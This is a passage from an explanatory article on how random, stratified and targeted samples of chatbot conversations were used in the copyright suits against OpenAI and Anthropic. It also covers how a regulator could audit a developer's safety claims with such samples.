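| 120 million | 1,200 | 6% | 7,200 | 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 2% | 84,000 | 0.7% |

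On these figures, 20 million was a reasonable compromise. Another 100 million conversations would have cut the worst-case margin of error from 14% to 6%, which would seldom change the outcome of a case.

OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations, but in October 2025 the newspapers asked for all 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the request in November.

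In its first appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) claimed the newspapers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their infringement allegations. In its revised December version, OpenAI (2025) more accurately described the figure as the newspapers' estimate. The newspapers made that estimate to calculate a sample size, and doing so did not mean they conceded that those conversations were useless as evidence.

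OpenAI also argued that removing names and contact details does not make a conversation private, since a user may describe an illness, an immigration problem or a trading strategy. In 2006, AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. OpenAI added that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs, which contained similar private information.

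As an alternative, OpenAI proposed finding the relevant conversations with search terms and matching sequences of words. It would use classifiers to sort the rest by type, so that the newspapers could learn how people used ChatGPT without reading what they wrote.

In her *Order*, Wang relied on two protections, the existing protective order and the removal of identifying details. She also asked why OpenAI had cited Concord to support its sample size but had not followed the later ruling in that case, which gave the publishers the entire sample. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over the sample.

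OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she ruled in December that all 20 million conversations were relevant. Those that reproduced articles could support the newspapers' claims, and the rest could support OpenAI's defence that most uses of ChatGPT are lawful. She thought the burden was minimal because sampling had already reduced tens of billions of conversations to 20 million. The next day, she ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors who were suing it.

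District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, calling them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court refused to allow the disclosure of irrelevant wiretapped calls. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT users had submitted their conversations voluntarily (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). That difference weakens the comparison, but people who tell a chatbot about an illness haven't agreed to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

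The newspapers had some good reasons to want more than search results. Their experts wanted to study, among other things, how often ChatGPT attributed false statements to the newspapers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Matching word sequences would probably miss an invented article, since it contains few of a newspaper's real sentences, although a search for the newspaper's name would often find it. The newspapers would also have had to trust OpenAI's classifiers.

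The court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over every match and a random sample of the other conversations, to check what the search had missed. That sample would have to be large. If the newspapers checked 50,000 unmatched conversations and found nothing relevant, the search could still have missed up to 1,200 in the full 20 million. If they checked a million and found nothing, it could have missed at most about 60. Even with the larger sample, OpenAI would have disclosed about 95% fewer conversations than if it had handed over all 20 million.

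### What a random sample can miss

Random samples are likely to miss rare but severe events. The publishers pointed out that one of Anthropic's founders had used Claude to look for their lyrics. That conversation could matter more to a jury than a thousand ordinary ones. But if the dataset held 500 million records, the court's sample had a 1% chance of including any particular record, and the publishers' larger sample would have had about a 5% chance.

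The same problem arises in safety work. Suppose a chatbot gives effective help with a weapon in five of 500 million conversations. A random sample of 5 million would miss all five about 95% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample with none would still be consistent with up to 300 such conversations in the whole dataset.

An average can also hide changes over time. Bloomberg Law reports that the 88 million further conversations Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026, including those from Project Giraffe, dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. A sample taken mostly from after the filter would understate how often ChatGPT had copied articles earlier. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the conversations as "recently discovered" and report that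 the parties were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference. With the additional conversations, the newspapers and authors would have more than five times as many as in the agreed sample.

Losing records that resemble the rest only makes the sample slightly smaller, but losing records that differ can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a million of the 20 million conversations are deleted, and these are ten times as likely as the others to contain copied articles. If 0.006% of the remaining 19 million contain copied articles, the true rate in the full sample was about 0.0087%. Taking more of the surviving conversations would not correct this error. In the dispute over deletions from OpenAI's sample, whether the missing conversations differed from the rest is therefore more important than how many there were.

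When one user makes many requests, a sample can overstate the number of people involved unless it links each user to their conversations. If one enthusiast made 30,000 requests for lyrics, a 1% sample would contain about 300 of them, and without a code identifying the user, they would appear to come from 300 different people. In March 2025, van Keulen let Anthropic replace ordinary users' names and email addresses with codes, provided the codes stayed linked to the prompts and Anthropic kept a key. Anthropic also had to identify its own staff and any publishers' accounts it knew of, which let experts separate the publishers' test prompts from ordinary use.

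Conversations are also clusters, because each can contain several prompts and replies. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations might contain 100 million prompt-reply pairs, but someone who gets one paragraph of an article often asks for the next. The effective number of independent pairs is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of pairs, *m* is the average number of pairs in a conversation, and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With five pairs per conversation and an *r* of 0.5, 100 million pairs are worth about 33 million independent ones. An expert who ignored this would report a margin that was too narrow.

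### Stratified and targeted samples

A stratified sample divides the records into groups and draws a random sample from each. This helps when one group is small but important. In Concord, van Keulen ordered 2.5 million pairs from the 27 days up to the filing of the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the 156 days after that. If people used Claude equally often throughout, a simple random sample of 5 million would have contained only about 740,000 pairs from the earlier period, about 44 of them with lyrics. The equal split should give about 150 pairs with lyrics from each period, which reduces the margin of error for the earlier period from about 30% to 16%.

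The publishers wanted to take records from fixed days around the filing date. Chen objected that this could confuse weekday habits, product updates or the publishers' own testing with normal use. Sampling at random from each whole period avoids most of these problems, but half the sample still comes from four weeks when the publishers may have been testing heavily.

The experts must also weight the two halves of the sample by the number of records in each period. Suppose 15% of all records come from before the lawsuit, and the rate was 0.010% then and 0.005% afterwards. A simple average of the two halves gives 0.0075%, but the overall rate is 0.00575%. The equal split makes the overall estimate less precise. If the rate was the same in both periods, the margin for the full six months is about 14% instead of 11.3%.

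Stratified samples can also reduce disclosure. Suppose a developer has 500 million conversations, and its safety filter has flagged 500,000 of them. Dangerous help appears in 25,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the others. A simple random sample of 5 million conversations would estimate the total with a margin of error of about 11%. An auditor could get about the same margin from 10,000 flagged conversations and 1.5 million others, so the developer would disclose about 70% fewer conversations. The auditor still has to sample unflagged conversations, because there is no other way to find out what the filter missed.

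A targeted sample contains only records chosen as likely to be relevant. The publishers in Concord used one alongside the random sample. For the 317 songs with distinctive titles, they wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics". Anthropic wanted only records in which the two appeared within five words of each other. Van Keulen adopted the publishers' compromise of 20 words, which was less likely to miss real requests for lyrics than Anthropic's limit and less likely to produce false matches than the publishers' original proposal.

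A targeted sample can provide many examples of copied lyrics, but it can't show how often Claude copies them, because the search determines which conversations appear. If a case concerns both whether Claude copied lyrics and how often, the parties therefore need a random sample as well as a targeted one.

### A regulator's sample

A regulator could use the same formula to check a developer's claims without collecting everyone's conversations. It should choose the margin of error based on how precise the answer must be to support its decision.

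Suppose a regulator will order changes to a chatbot if more than 0.1% of its conversations give dangerous help. It starts with a pilot sample of 100,000 conversations and finds ten that do, a rate of 0.01%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.005% and 0.018%. This is far below the limit, so the regulator can stop there. If the limit were 0.012%, the pilot would not be enough. Distinguishing 0.010% from 0.012% requires a margin of error of no more than 20% of the rate, which by Chen's calculation takes 960,304 records.

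The regulator also has to prevent the developer from choosing flattering records, and could do so as follows:

1. The developer gives the regulator a numbered list of all its conversations, with dates and coded user names but no text, and states which periods have deleted records.
2. The regulator picks the numbers at random, separately for each product version and for flagged and unflagged conversations.
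3. The developer removes names and contact details, then runs the regulator's search on its own computers.
4. The regulator's staff read the matches and enough of the other conversations to measure what the search misses.
5. The developer agrees before it sees the results not to dispute that the sample is representative.

A developer could still leave conversations off the list. The regulator can test for this by holding a few hundred conversations through ordinary customer accounts and checking that they appear on the list. The regulator should also require the developer to report every severe incident it finds, since even a very large random sample would probably miss most of them.
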